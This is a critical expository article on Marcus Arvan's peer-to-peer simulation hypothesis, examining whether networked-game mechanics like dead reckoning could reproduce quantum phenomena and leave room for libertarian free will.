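# Marcus Arvan's peer-to-peer simulation hypothesis of physics and free will

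## What the peer-to-peer simulation hypothesis says

The peer-to-peer simulation hypothesis (the P2P Hypothesis) is the claim that our universe has the structure of an online game that many linked computers run together, with no central machine recording where things are. Marcus Arvan, a philosopher at the University of Tampa, has defended it since 2013. He thinks it would explain why matter obeys the odd laws of quantum mechanics, the physics of very small things, and how people could choose freely in a world where every event seems to have a physical cause.

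The idea that we might live in a computer simulation predates Arvan's work. Its best-known defence is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's simulation argument, which depends on how many simulated people there are likely to be. Arvan adds a claim about the network that runs the simulation. Two simulated worlds could look much alike from the inside but run on quite different networks, and Arvan holds that a peer-toeer network produces quantum-like behaviour just by the way its parts exchange information.

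### Servers and peers

In *A Unified Explanation of Quantum Phenomena?* (2014), Arvan starts from the distinction game programmers draw between dedicated-server and peer-to-peer networks. In a game with a dedicated server, one computer holds the authoritative state of the simulated world, such as each player's position and each bullet's speed. The players' machines use this information to draw the scene. They may fall behind or draw something wrongly, but the server's record still determines where the bullet is.

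In a peer-to-peer game, each player's computer, or node, runs its own version of the world and exchanges messages with the others. There is no central server, so if eight computers place a bullet in eight slightly different spots, no other computer holds the correct position.

Arvan illustrates the problem with a gunfight. Two players, on computers A and B, shoot at each other at nearly the same moment. Computer A registers its own player's shot immediately, before the message about the other shot arrives, so on A's screen player A kills player B before B can fire. On B's screen the opposite happens. Messages can also arrive in the wrong order. If computer A receives the message about its player's death before the message about the shot, the player dies before being hit, and an effect seems to precede its cause. Arvan thinks programmers could overcome these problems with enough processing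 power and careful error correction, and that the universe has abundant computing power.

The peer-to-peer design also copes better with growth, because each new player adds a computer to share the work instead of only adding to a server's load. In *Glitches in the Matrix?*, a later manuscript, Arvan takes this as a reason to expect that a simulation with eight billion players would be peer-to-peer. On DelphiTools, the programmer Eric Grange makes a similar case for decentralised simulations.

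*Glitches* lists three causes of the versions drifting apart. Latency is the time a message takes to travel between nodes. Lag, as Arvan uses the word, is the further delay that builds up when the network is congested, and it varies from machine to machine. Packet loss occurs when a message, which travels in small bundles of data, never arrives. Many games redraw the picture 60 times a second, and sending updates to every other player at that rate would take too many resources, so each machine has to fill the gaps itself.

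The usual method is dead reckoning, which comes from navigation. It involves predicting an object's present position from its last known position, speed and direction, and correcting the prediction when an update arrives. For example, a navigator who knows an aircraft's position, speed and direction at nine o'clock can work out where it should be at half past nine.

Suppose player A is running along a wall at 10 metres per second, and A's computer sends out a position every fifth of a second. The first message puts the runner at the 50-metre mark, so computer B draws the runner at 51 metres a tenth of a second later and at 52 metres after two tenths. But the runner stopped at 51. The next message reports this, but takes 0.05 seconds to arrive, by which time B has the runner at 52.5 metres and must move the runner back 1.5 metres. If that message gets lost, B keeps the runner going until the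 following one arrives at 0.45 seconds, and the error grows to 3.5 metres.

A runner who jumped backwards would look absurd, so programmers make the figure slide to its corrected position along a smooth curve, or blend the predicted motion with the reported one. They want a "believable" world, in which all the players see nearly the same things at nearly the same time. The hypothesis depends on the small differences that remain between machines. Each screen shows the bullet in one place, but across all the machines it is in several places at once, with more machines showing it in some places than in others. Arvan sees the outline of quantum mechanics in this.

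### The quantum features Arvan wants to explain

Quantum mechanics predicts the results of experiments on electrons, atoms and photons (the particles of light) extremely well. Before a measurement, an electron is generally in a superposition, a state that combines several possible results, such as several locations, none of which is yet definite. Measurement yields one result, and on some accounts the state itself changes at that moment from the combination to the single result, which physicists call collapse. The theory generally gives only the probability of each result, a feature known as quantum indeterminacy.

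Wave-particle duality is the fact that the same object behaves in some ways like a particle, which is found at a point, and in others like a wave, which spreads out. The standard demonstration is the double-slit experiment, in which experimenters send photons one at a time towards a barrier with two slits. Each photon leaves a single dot on the screen behind, as a particle would, but after many photons the dots form bright and dark stripes, as two overlapping waves would. If a detector records which slit each photon goes through, the stripes disappear.

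The stripes come from interference. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *The Zen Anti-Interpretation of Quantum Mechanics*, defines a quantum state as a vector, or list, of complex numbers that encodes everything there is to know about a system. These numbers, called amplitudes, can be positive or negative, or can involve the square root of minus one. To find the probability of a result, one adds the amplitudes of all the ways of reaching it, then squares the size of the total. If two paths lead to the same detector and each has an amplitude of 1/2, either path alone would give a probability of 1/4. Together they give (1/2 + 1/2)² = 1, so the particle is certain to arrive. If the second amplitude is −1/2 instead, the total is zero and the particle never arrives, although it sometimes would if only one path were available. Ordinary probabilities cannot cancel like this because they are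 never negative.

Two or more systems are entangled when their joint state can't be described by giving each system its own separate state. Measurements on two entangled particles can give correlated results however far apart the particles are. Arvan puts it more strongly, saying that a change to one particle instantly changes the other. Even if that is true, nobody can use the effect to send a message.

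In footnotes to the 2014 paper, Arvan acknowledges that superposition and collapse, which are among these features, appear only in some interpretations of quantum mechanics. He assumes them for the sake of argument.

### Interpreting the theory and explaining it

An interpretation of quantum mechanics is an account of what the world is like, given equations that hardly anyone disputes. On the Copenhagen interpretation, very roughly, a particle is in a superposition until a measurement collapses it. On the many-worlds interpretation, collapse never happens. Every possible result occurs, each in its own branch of reality, and observers see only the branch they are in. On Bohmian mechanics, there is one world, particles always have definite positions, and a wave guides them. We get probabilities because we cannot know the positions exactly.

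Arvan objects that all of these interpretations give the content of the quantum laws but leave the existence of those laws as a brute fact. If many-worlds is correct, for example, we know what the theory means but still don't know why reality should keep branching according to this particular mathematics. Bohmians likewise need to explain why there are guiding waves.

*Glitches* illustrates what is missing with an analogy to people who live on the face of a giant clock. They could write exact equations for the motion of the hands, then argue forever about whether hidden variables coordinate the hands or whether the coordination is just a law of nature. Arvan thinks they should instead conclude that they live on a clock, because a clock's mechanism would produce exactly the motions they observe.

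The clock comparison sets a high standard, though, because a clock's gears fix exactly how many times the second hand goes round for each turn of the minute hand. A mechanism that gave only roughly the right motions would be much less convincing. One can also ask, in turn, why there is a network with these rules. Arvan could fairly answer that explanation has to stop somewhere, and that a deeper account is still worth having. In 2013 he gave the example of carbon dioxide, whose behaviour quantum physics explains more completely than chemistry does. But defenders of many-worlds can also say that explanation stops somewhere. So the complaint against interpretations is strong only if the network yields the quantum rules from something simpler, and whether it does depends on the network's details rather than the general idea of a network.

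### How the hypothesis developed

Brian Whitworth compared physics with the workings of a multiplayer game before Arvan did. In *The Virtual Reality Conjecture* (2011), he proposed that the physical world is the output of non-physical processing on a grid of connected nodes. A photon, on this account, is a program whose copies spread across the grid like a ripple. When they reach a screen, the nodes there are already busy and overload. The dot appears at the node that restarts the whole program, and the other copies vanish. Whitworth and Arvan both explain collapse through networking, but Whitworth attributes it to overloaded nodes, while Arvan attributes it to nodes that hold different versions of the world. Whitworth's nodes also generate space. Whitworth rejects mind-body dualism, the view that the mind is at least partly non-physical, whereas Arvan builds on it.

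In *A New Theory of Free Will* (2013), Arvan combines that view with six other controversial hypotheses. Two of these are that past, present and future all exist timelessly, and that the physical universe consists of information "written" on the cosmological horizon, the boundary of what we can observe. Arvan argues that if all seven are true, the physical world is like the data on a game disc, which contains many possible histories, and each conscious mind is like the console that reads it. His new theory of free will, Libertarian Compatibilism, adds that these minds choose which history gets played.

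The 2014 paper, like its predecessor, appeared in *The Philosophical Forum*. It covers only quantum mechanics, and Arvan offers it as a sketch meant to get physicists, mathematicians and computer scientists to build and test such simulations. *The Peer-to-Peer Hypothesis and a New Theory of Free Will* (Arvan, 2015), an overview for the online magazine *Scientia Salon*, extends the list of physical features from five to eight. The additions include the relativity of time to observers and the Planck length, which he treats as the minimum length that can be measured. Arvan also claims to explain four philosophical problems, including free will.

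The list grew again in *The P2P Simulation Hypothesis and Meta-Problem of Everything*, a manuscript that starts from the philosopher David Chalmers's "meta-problem of consciousness", the problem of explaining why people think consciousness is so hard to explain. Arvan widens this to ask why the world appears to have any of its puzzling features. He counts fourteen of them across physics and metaphysics, and offers the P2P Hypothesis as the only unified answer he knows of. The manuscript has no date or journal name, but it responds to work by Chalmers from 2018, so it dates from that year or later.

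*Glitches in the Matrix?* appears to be unpublished. Arvan thanks audiences at a 2022 workshop in Tel Aviv and cites a web page he visited on 29 September 2022, so the surviving version dates from that autumn or later. The directory PhilPeople lists it without a journal or a year. It also lists a 2022 article in the *Australasian Journal of Philosophy* in which Arvan raises doubts about simulation arguments. In *Glitches*, Arvan adds dead reckoning because the earlier papers had no clear mechanism for interference and other details, and he calls the result the Many-Interacting-Simulations interpretation. He acknowledges that it does not reproduce the equations of quantum mechanics, and compares its aim with that of Darwin, who made a case for natural selection without an adequate theory of genetics.

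Arvan's emphasis shifts in *Glitches*, though he does not discuss the change. In his 2013 and 2015 papers, the nodes are, in effect, conscious minds. In *Glitches*, they are mostly computers with limited processing power, whose programmers take shortcuts. This later picture gives him much more to use in explaining physics, but its place for free choice is less obvious.

### The trouble with *Halo*

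The hypothesis takes at least the term "peer-to-peer" in its name from an anonymous commenter's correction. Arvan's running example in 2013 was the shooting game *Halo*. In his description, each console places a bullet in a slightly different position, and no console's version is authoritative. The commenter pointed out that this describes a peer-to-peer network, whereas *Halo 3* depends on a dedicated server. Arvan conceded the point in a footnote but kept the example. He argued that designers choose servers for convenience and economy, and that very large games, the ones most like our world, still use the peer-to-peer format. He named *World of Warcraft* as one of the peer-to-peer games.

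A year later he wrote that "very few" online games have a peer-to-peer structure, because consistent error correction is so difficult. *World of Warcraft* runs on its publisher's servers, so the two statements can't be reconciled by supposing that the few peer-to-peer games are the biggest ones. He nonetheless cites *Halo 3* again in the "meta-problem" manuscript, as a game that settles a gunfight like the one above by killing both players after the fact.

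The slip matters little for the hypothesis, since the universe could have this structure even if no company has ever sold a game that does. But it damages the 2013 argument, in which Arvan relies heavily on the claim that existing online games are the only working model people have built that reproduces the general features of quantum mechanics. A game with a server instead models a world in which a bullet has a definite position and the players see it imperfectly.

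The odd effects can also occur in games with a server. A contributor to Physics Forums, in a thread titled *quantum phenomena as emergent property in networked computer simulation*, describes a sailing game in which the players' machines use dead reckoning between messages from a server, and reports objects that exist at more than one position or interfere with themselves. Delay and prediction are enough to produce these effects. Only a peer-to-peer game can lack a correct version altogether, but Arvan's own 2014 example is awkward for him because the peer-to-peer games that he says work well require every player to move before the world updates. This leaves little chance for the bullet's position to differ between machines.

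## Whether a peer-to-peer network would reproduce quantum mechanics

The main example in the 2014 paper has eight computers tracking one bullet. At a given moment, four of them place it at location B, two at A, one at C and one at D. An instant earlier, three had the bullet at A, and the other five had it at B, C, D, E and F. Arvan argues that these two snapshots show four quantum features.

The bullet is in superposition because it is at A, B, C and D together in the simulation as a whole. Collapse happens on any one screen, when a player looks and sees the bullet in a single place.

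Indeterminacy comes from the updates. Each computer receives the positions where the others put the bullet and must predict where they will put it next, but their records of its past differ. Of the four computers that now have it at B, two previously had it at A, one at C and one at E. Arvan supposes that the simulation's laws send a bullet to different places depending on where it has just been, so a computer that receives a mixture of histories can only give probabilities for the bullet's next position.

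Wave-particle duality follows from looking at the network in two ways. Each computer shows a particle, but across the network, the number of computers showing the particle at each location rises and falls over time. Arvan calls this number the amplitude, and its change from one instant to the next the wavelength.

The eight-machine network is quite a good picture of superposition and collapse. The word "amplitude" is misleading, though, because Arvan's amplitudes are counts of machines and can't cancel as quantum amplitudes do. Someone who could read all eight machines and every message in transit might also be able to predict the next frame exactly, so the odds may reflect only the information each machine lacks. Bohmian mechanics treats chance in much the same way, so this doesn't refute the hypothesis, but it makes Bell's theorem relevant.

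### The photon at the mirror

Arvan explains entanglement using two computers and a half-silvered mirror, which lets through half the light and reflects the rest. Both computers track the same photon on its way to the mirror, but computer A places it at location A and computer B places it at location B. Under the programmed laws, a photon from A passes through the mirror and a photon from B bounces back. Computer A then places the photon behind the mirror, and computer B places it in front.

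The computers then exchange messages. If the program has no rule for breaking the tie, both computers end up with the photon in both places. They also treat it as one object, so any change to one copy is a change to the other. Arvan concludes that this is "precisely what quantum entanglement is in our world".

But a half-silvered mirror puts a single photon into a superposition of two paths. It does not create an entangled pair, and detectors on the two paths never both register the photon. Physicists usually make entangled photons with other devices, such as a crystal that converts one photon into two. Entangled pairs are puzzling because of how the results match when experimenters choose different measurements on each side. Nobody chooses a measurement in the mirror example, so at best it gives a second model of superposition.

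### Agreement between observers

Quantum mechanics predicts that two people will get the same result if they measure the same property of a particle one straight after the other and nothing disturbs it in between. But on Arvan's eight computers, one player sees the bullet at A and another sees it at B, even though both have measured its position.

A commenter who signed as Quentin raised this objection when Arvan announced his 2013 paper on a philosophy blog. Quentin argued that a game in which different observers can see a leaf in different positions does not reproduce quantum mechanics, in which the leaf is in a superposition when nobody observes it. Arvan replied that the unobserved leaf is in a superposition, because the network as a whole represents it in many positions, and that any one machine collapses the superposition by measuring the leaf. This reply accounts for the superposition,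 but two observers could still see the leaf in different places. Most of the other objections in this section apply textbook physics and do not come from named critics.

One repair would have the first machine that displays an object send its result to the others, which would then adopt it. Arvan came close to proposing this in 2015, when he wrote that what one computer measures affects what the others are likely to measure. If these messages always arrived before any signal the players could send inside the game, no two players would catch the disagreement. But the superposition would then exist only among machines that had not yet displayed the object, and they would all have to adopt the first result. The network would therefore have a correct answer for that object, much as a dedicated server does.

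*Glitches* makes the problem worse in one respect. Arvan writes there that two players who zoom in on the same projectile will see its particles in different places, and that players would barely notice a gap of a millimetre between machines. Laboratory instruments measure positions much more finely than that, and their measurements agree with one another.

### Counts and amplitudes

Suppose 1 in 10 particles fired at a barrier lands on a certain spot when only the left slit is open, and the same is true when only the right slit is open. If some nodes send the particle through the left slit and others send it through the right, and we just add up the counts, then 2 in 10 land there when both slits are open. A count is never negative, so opening a second slit can't reduce the total.

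Quantum mechanics adds amplitudes instead. Each slit contributes an amplitude of size √(1/10), or about 0.316. Where the two amplitudes have the same sign, they add up to 0.632, which squares to a probability of 4 in 10. Where they have opposite signs, they cancel and no particles arrive. The probability varies from spot to spot between 0 and 4 in 10, and the dark stripes are the places where it is at or near 0.

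This rules out a network that only tallies independent versions, but not every model based on counting, because the versions could influence one another. For example, if a machine sends the particle through the left slit, opening the right slit might still change where it lands. Arvan's machines exchange messages, so he could have such a model, but he needs a rule for the exchange that leaves the dark stripes empty, and the 2014 paper doesn't give one.

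### Bell's theorem

In 1964 the physicist John Bell proved that a large class of theories cannot match the predictions of quantum mechanics for entangled particles. The usual test is the CHSH version, which takes its name from the initials of Clauser, Horne, Shimony and Holt. Two distant experimenters each receive one particle of a pair. One chooses between measurement settings a and a′, and the other between b and b′. Every result is +1 or −1. For each combination of settings, they multiply their two results and average over many runs, which gives a number E. They then calculate

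S = E(a, b) − E(a, b′) + E(a′, b) + E(a′, b′).

Suppose shared instructions fix the particles' measurement results in advance, and neither side can affect the other. Each pair then has four fixed results, A, A′, B and B′, each either +1 or −1. The sum for each pair is A(B − B′) + A′(B + B′). One bracket is always 0 and the other is +2 or −2, so the sum is always 2 or −2, and its average, S, cannot exceed 2. Quantum mechanics allows S to reach 2√2, about 2.83, and many experiments have found values above 2.

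Arvan's network can escape this limit. Two particles that are light years apart in the simulation might run on neighbouring machines, and a message between those machines doesn't have to cross simulated space. The machine handling one particle could then use the setting chosen for the other. Bell's proof assumes this cannot happen, so the network has an advantage over a theory of local instructions. In *Glitches*, Arvan cites a related argument by the philosopher Nina Emery that the brain-in-a-vat hypothesis would elegantly explain the correlations.

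But a network like this could also produce stronger correlations than quantum mechanics allows. A program with access to both settings could make the two results match for three of the combinations and differ for (a, b′), which gives S = 4. It could also make one experimenter's results depend on the other's choice, which would let the two send each other instant messages. In our world, as far as anyone has found, the correlations stop at 2√2 and nobody can use them to signal. Banning signalling would not produce that limit, because a program can reach S = 4 while each experimenter's own results still look like coin tosses. Arvan would need a further rule that stops the correlations at 2√2, and he hasn't proposed one.

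*How Simulating the Universe Could Yield Quantum Mechanics*, an online essay that doesn't mention Arvan, has the same difficulty. Its author proposes that two entangled photons refer to a single shared variable in the computer's memory, so that a change to one changes the other. The author expects this to match the Bell experiments, but accepts that it would also let people learn faster than light whether a distant pair was still entangled, which quantum mechanics forbids.

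Quentin had asked about Bell's theorem too. Arvan first answered that his theory covers the general features of quantum mechanics, not specifics such as these experiments. He later said that he hadn't been thinking carefully, and gave an example from *Halo*, where stepping on one patch of ground may instantly change another patch elsewhere. But a player could use those patches to send Morse code, whereas entangled particles can't be used to send messages. Arvan also wrote that measuring one particle's spin makes the other's uncertain, with a 50% chance of each value. In the standard case, however, once one particle's spin along some direction is measured as up, its partner's spin along that direction is certain to be down.

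### The fuller account in *Glitches*

In *Glitches*, Arvan tries to supply the missing mechanism using techniques programmers use to hide delay. Errors scatter the machines' estimates of an object's position around a central value in roughly a bell curve. Arvan compares this to a Gaussian wave packet, the bell-shaped bundle of waves physicists often use to represent a moving particle. Each machine keeps correcting its estimate, so the plotted path zigzags around the line of travel. Programmers smooth the zigzag with splines, curves fitted to a series of points, and the smoothed path looks like a wave. In three dimensions it can also twist around the line of travel. Arvan connects this twisting with the complex numbers in quantum mechanics, which can describe rotations.

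Arvan describes the comparison as "extremely coarse-grained", and a simple check supports this. If the machines make corrections at fixed intervals, an object moving twice as fast travels twice as far between corrections, so its spline wave is twice as long. By contrast, doubling an electron's speed halves its wavelength, at speeds well below that of light. A programmer could adjust the intervals to match this, but only by building the quantum rule into the simulation.

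The next technique renders only what some player can see. The game *No Man's Sky* has over 18 quintillion planets, and no console draws them all at once. Arvan argues that a simulated world would have to treat particles the same way. By his estimate, if two machines disagree by a millimetre about where a projectile is, they must allow for about 10¹³ possible positions for a single electron in it. Following every path would take too much computation, so each machine would represent them all with a spline wave and give the electron a definite position only when a player zooms in.

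A detector at the slits destroys the interference stripes even if nobody reads it, so the cause can't be a player's view. Quantum mechanics is also an odd choice for a programmer who wants to save computing resources. Describing the positions and velocities of fifty classical particles takes 300 numbers, while describing a general entangled state of fifty particles, each with only two possible states, takes about 10¹⁵.

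Arvan adds path blending to get the stripes. Each machine averages its own predicted path with the paths it receives from others. The machines draw their spline waves in slightly different places. Near the centre, where they mostly agree, the waves are in step and average to a strong wave. Farther out, where the errors are larger, the waves are out of step and cancel. Arvan says this is exactly what the double-slit experiment shows.

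This improves on the 2014 head counts, because a spline swings to both sides of a line and two splines can therefore cancel. But they cancel in sideways displacement, and an average displacement of zero puts the particle on the line. It does not produce a dark stripe, which is a place where no particle arrives. The account also gives one strong region that fades outwards, while the real pattern alternates between bright and dark many times.

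The spacing of the real stripes is λL/d, where λ is the wavelength, L is the distance to the screen and d is the distance between the slits. Green light with a wavelength of 500 nanometres, passing through slits half a millimetre apart, makes stripes one millimetre apart on a screen a metre away. Halving the distance between the slits doubles the spacing. Arvan's account doesn't connect the pattern to the distance between the slits, so it doesn't predict the spacing.

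Arvan's own illustrations of blending are also awkward for him, because he needs blending to create ripples, while programmers use it to remove them. In one illustration, a car driving in a circle seems to weave in and out on other players' screens until blending smooths its path. In the best results he reports, the blended path follows the real one almost perfectly.

Particles behave as waves even when there is only one slit, which Arvan denies. Light that passes through a single narrow slit spreads into a wide bright band with fainter bands on either side, which is called single-slit diffraction. For a slit of width w, the central band is 2λL/w across, so the same green light and a slit a tenth of a millimetre wide give a band of about ten millimetres. Arvan's explanation for the supposed difference is that the machines have enough computing power to track a particle through one slit in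 full, so they use the shortcut only for two. He suggests that we could estimate the network's computing limits from this difference. He could drop the claim and leave the shortcut on all the time, but he would then lose his account of when the machines use it and the estimate of their limits.

### Wigner's friend

The physicist Eugene Wigner imagined a friend in a sealed room, watching a screen that may or may not flash. The friend sees one result, but Wigner, outside, has to describe the whole room as a superposition until he looks in. In Arvan's version, each of them has a computer. The friend's machine renders the flash, while Wigner's holds only a set of probabilities based on updates from other machines. When Wigner opens the door, his machine renders the result too. So neither ever sees a superposition, and collapse happens at a different time for each.

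The network picture fits the Wigner's friend story better than it fits the double slit, but in it Wigner just hasn't learned the result yet. In quantum mechanics, Wigner could in principle perform an interference experiment on the whole room, with results that would be impossible if the screen had simply flashed or not flashed. On Arvan's account, the friend's machine has already settled whether the screen flashed. Quentin had made the same objection about games in general, that not knowing a definite fact is different from quantum indeterminacy.

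Arvan cites a 2019 experiment by Proietti and colleagues as evidence that two observers can experience different realities. The experiment lends his model little support, because its "observers" were photons and because that conclusion rests on assumptions that include locality (roughly, no instant influence at a distance), which does not hold in Arvan's network.

Arvan defends not deriving the wave function by drawing a comparison with Darwin. Publishing a promising idea before its details are ready is reasonable, but Darwin had no established equations of heredity to compare his theory with. The equations of quantum mechanics are a century old, so anyone who proposes a definite rule for the network can test it against them now.

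### Many interacting worlds

Arvan cites a model that does have a definite rule. In *Quantum phenomena modelled by interactions between many classical worlds*, Hall, Deckert and Wiseman (2014) replace the wave function with a huge but finite number of worlds. Each world is a complete universe whose particles have definite positions and obey Newton's laws, with an additional force between worlds whose particles are in nearly the same arrangement. Probabilities arise because we don't know which world we are in, and each is equally likely to be ours. Arvan suggests that these worlds may be simulations.

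In the simplest version, each world contains one particle on a line, at positions x₁ < x₂ < … < x_N. The energy of the interaction between the worlds is

U = (ħ²/8m) Σ [1/(xₙ₊₁ − xₙ) − 1/(xₙ − xₙ₋₁)]²,

where m is the particle's mass and ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π. The energy rises steeply when two neighbouring worlds get close, so they repel each other.

Hall and colleagues use this to calculate several quantum effects. When two worlds approach a barrier that neither particle has the energy to cross, the repulsion speeds up the one in front and slows down the one behind. The first can then cross while the second turns back, much as in quantum tunnelling. For a particle on a spring, the lowest possible energy with N worlds is 1 − 1/N of the quantum value, so 11 worlds give 91% of it. For the double slit, they started 41 worlds in two clusters, and the worlds gathered into bands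 that resembled the quantum pattern "at least qualitatively".

So a model that counts worlds can produce dark stripes, because the worlds push one another out of the dark places. This helps Arvan by showing that the problem with counts has a solution. But the solution needs repulsion, whereas error correction through dead reckoning and path blending brings the machines' versions closer together. A free particle's wave packet keeps spreading, and Hall and colleagues reproduce the rate with any number of worlds, but a well-made game keeps its versions close together. Programmers could add a repulsive rule to a network, but making the game believable gives them no reason to.

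The many-worlds calculation matches quantum mechanics exactly only with infinitely many worlds, and the 2014 paper leaves spin and Bell's theorem for later. *Quantum mechanics as a deterministic theory of a continuum of worlds* (2014) objects that the worlds must start out distributed as quantum mechanics prescribes. According to *Nonlocality in Bell's theorem, in Bohm's theory, and in Many Interacting Worlds Theorising* (2018), the simple formula fails for wave functions that are zero at some points, and a better one has to involve more neighbouring worlds. *Pilot-Wave Theory without Nonlocality* (2022) lists nonlocality among the difficulties that the approach's supporters admit.

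Researchers have nevertheless kept extending the many-interacting-worlds method. *Quantum Cosmology Without Singularities* (2025) applies it to cosmology. *Simulation of smooth models of potentials with singular point using Many-Interacting-Worlds Method* (2026) lists oscillators in several dimensions and particles with spin 1/2 among the systems the method has reproduced.

Hackebill and Poirier (2026) raise a more recent objection in *On Hydrodynamic Formulations of Quantum Mechanics and the Problem of Sparse Ontology*. They point out that each measurement-like event divides the worlds into groups with different results. Each split leaves fewer worlds in each group, until they are too far apart to affect one another and stop behaving quantum mechanically. They argue that this problem affects any model that gets probabilities by counting separate components and lets only nearby ones interact.

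If Arvan's network worked this way, the eight billion nodes he imagines would run out quickly. After 33 measurements, each with two equally likely results, about one node would be left for each sequence of results. He could avoid this by having all the nodes adopt each result, as in the repair described earlier. The network would then have to spread its versions out again after every measurement, in the proportions quantum mechanics requires, and he has no rule for that.

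## Whether the hypothesis makes room for free will

Arvan's account of free will requires a stored world that contains many possible histories, and players outside that world who choose among them. The account doesn't depend on whether the network reproduces the interference stripes correctly.

Libertarian free will is the power to make choices that no prior causes or laws determine. Causal closure is the thesis that every physical event that has a cause has a sufficient physical cause. If closure holds, the firing of nerve cells is enough to lift someone's arm, and a free choice seems to play no part in causing the movement. Philosophers usually respond by giving up one of the two, or by defining free will so that determined choices can count as free. Arvan intends Libertarian Compatibilism to keep both by placing the choice outside the physical world.

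### The seven hypotheses

Arvan builds the theory from seven hypotheses. He argues only that each is a live possibility with some evidence for it, and he admits that the fifth and sixth are unpopular.

- Eternalism: past, present and future things all exist, much as distant places do. One argument for it is that, in relativity, observers in relative motion disagree about which events are happening now.
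- The multiverse: the universe we observe is a small part of a vast array of alternative pasts, presents and futures.
- The holographic principle: the physical universe consists of information on a distant two-dimensional surface.
- Mind-body dualism: the mind, or some of its properties, is non-physical. Arvan's favourite argument is that science describes only how things relate to one another, while the look of red is something simple in itself.
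- The subjectivity of time's flow: time passes only in consciousness.
- The further-fact view of personal identity: being the same person over time is a basic fact, beyond any continuity of body or psychology. A teleporter's perfect copy of Captain Kirk could have all of Kirk's memories and still be someone else.
- A single experienced timeline: conscious observers experience only one of the multiverse's histories.

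In Arvan's comparison with a game disc, the first three hypotheses describe the disc and the next three describe the minds that read it. According to the last, all the minds read the same history.

The seven hypotheses don't establish that anyone chooses. They could all be true of minds that passively watch whatever history chance or law selects, much as a CD player reads a disc without picking the song. Arvan therefore adds the premise that we feel as though we choose freely, and argues that if dualism is true, this feeling "may be veridical", meaning accurate. His formal conclusion is that Libertarian Compatibilism may be true. In the paper's abstract, he makes the stronger claim that the hypotheses "jointly imply" the theory. A year later, he wrote that they "jointly entail" that our reality has a peer-to-peer structure.

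The evidence for all seven hypotheses together is also weaker than the evidence for each one. If each had a 50% chance of being true and they were independent, the chance that all seven are true would be under 1%. They aren't independent, since Arvan argues that a dualist should also accept the fifth hypothesis, but all seven together still can't be more likely than the least likely one.

Many philosophers think that causal closure rules out libertarian free will. If Arvan's model is coherent and contains both, it would prove them wrong, even if the model is unlikely to be true.

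### Raising a hand and saying hello

Arvan illustrates the joint choice with two people and six timelines. He chooses to raise his hand, which happens in three of the timelines, and Mary chooses to say hello, which happens in two. Both actions happen in only one timeline, so their choices together leave that one, and both of them experience it.

The choices in the example leave a single timeline because of the numbers used. If Mary had chosen to keep quiet, two timelines would have remained, and nothing in the example would determine which one the pair experienced. In a real multiverse, countless timelines would contain the same raised hand and hello, differing only in details such as where a leaf fell or an electron landed.

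On the Philosophy of Brains blog, Quentin, the commenter who questioned the quantum analogy, asked whether someone who measures an electron's spin chooses the result. He said that it doesn't feel that way, and that if the electron chooses instead, the theory seems to entail panpsychism, the view that mind is present throughout nature. Arvan replied that his view is a "hybrid panpsychism" with two sources of uncertainty. Network delays produce random results for ordinary objects, such as electrons and leaves. Free choices add a non-random effect, but only in the bodies and brains of beings with free will.

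The label is misleading, because on this answer electrons have no minds and choose nothing. This lets Arvan avoid panpsychism, but it also means that conscious choices no longer select the whole timeline, which they did in the 2013 paper. Quentin objected that the network noise would then already explain collapse, making the free choices superfluous, and that the extra effect in brains is speculative. Arvan replied that he predicts two kinds of collapse and explains both more deeply than existing interpretations do. Quentin seems right about the physics, since Arvan could remove the free choices without changing his account of electrons. Whether they are superfluous altogether depends on whether the brain effect exists.

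Choices can also conflict. Suppose Arvan and Mary both choose to sit in the last empty chair. No timeline contains both outcomes, so there is none left for them to experience. Arvan says only that the network processes the players' choices together, so that each console reads "complementary" code and the laws of the game hold. He doesn't say whose choice fails. He could say that people freely choose only what to attempt. Both would then walk towards the chair in the selected timeline, and ordinary physics would determine who got there first. This would resolve most conflicts, provided the multiverse has a timeline for every combination of attempts.

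### The replay argument

After a game of *Halo*, players can switch to "theater" mode and watch an exact replay. Arvan argues that an observer trapped inside the game would see a series of events, each leading inevitably to the next, and would conclude that free will was impossible. Yet the players outside had chosen how the game went. In 2015, Arvan compared this with relativity. A person in a lift falling at a steady speed can't tell that it is moving, but someone outside sees it rush past. He suggests that our actions could similarly be determined in one frame of reference and free in another.

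A recording plays back the same way every time because the machine has stored what happened. Someone who films a hundred coin tosses will see the same results at every viewing, whether or not the laws of physics determined how the coins fell. Determinism is the different claim that an earlier state of the world, together with its laws, fixes later states. Testing that claim in a game would mean restarting from the same position and letting the players play again.

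In the "meta-problem" manuscript, Arvan says that Pac-Man's behaviour would look determined from inside the video game because nobody there could observe the player's inputs. But suppose Pac-Man reaches the same junction in two games, with everything on the screen in the same place, and turns left in one and right in the other. The inhabitants would see a turn with no sufficient cause in their world, which violates causal closure. Arvan comes close to conceding this when he writes that scientists inside *Halo* could give only probabilities for what a player's character would do next.

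The comparison with relativity doesn't help either. Observers in relativity disagree about speeds, but they agree about which events could have caused which. If a player's choice helped cause an event in the game, an inhabitant who thinks the game's physics alone caused it is mistaken. At most, the argument would show that causal closure could be an illusion, but Arvan set out to find room for free will in a world that really is causally closed.

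Arvan can make a better defence by appealing to the multiverse. Even if every event within each timeline has a sufficient physical cause, choosing which timeline to experience would not disturb those causes, just as choosing a film does not change its plot. This avoids a standard objection to dualism, that a non-physical mind could not move matter. The choices would also matter a great deal. If someone pulled a child from a river, the timeline in which the child drowned would still exist, but nobody would experience it.

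Choices made partway through a timeline pose a problem for the hypothesis. If two timelines obey the same deterministic laws and match in every physical detail up to the moment of choice, they must also match afterwards, so there are no different futures to choose between. The hypothesis could avoid this problem if the mind jumped to a timeline whose past was already slightly different. Arvan does describe consciousness as "hopping" between bodies, which is why he needs the further-fact view of identity. But the history a person experienced would then combine one timeline's past with another's future, and neither timeline's physics would explain the transition.

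The laws could instead leave some events to chance. The timelines could then fork without breaking any law, but the predicted odds would still pose a problem for free will. Suppose that on 100 occasions quantum mechanics gives an even chance of the brain event that raises Arvan's hand. His hand should go up about 50 times, with a standard deviation of 5. If he has good reasons to raise it and does so 80 times, that is six standard deviations above the prediction. If his choices always matched the predicted odds, no one could tell them from coin tosses. Arvan accepts that free choices would depart from those odds.

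### A prediction about brains

Arvan predicts that the random collapse of quantum states should be "subtly violated in non-random ways" inside human brains. He illustrates this with Master Chief, the hero of the video game *Halo*. Scientists inside the game could work out the odds of each thing Master Chief might do in a given situation, and these odds would reflect the player's habits. If the game simulated his brain, that brain would therefore obey slightly different physics from a bullet.

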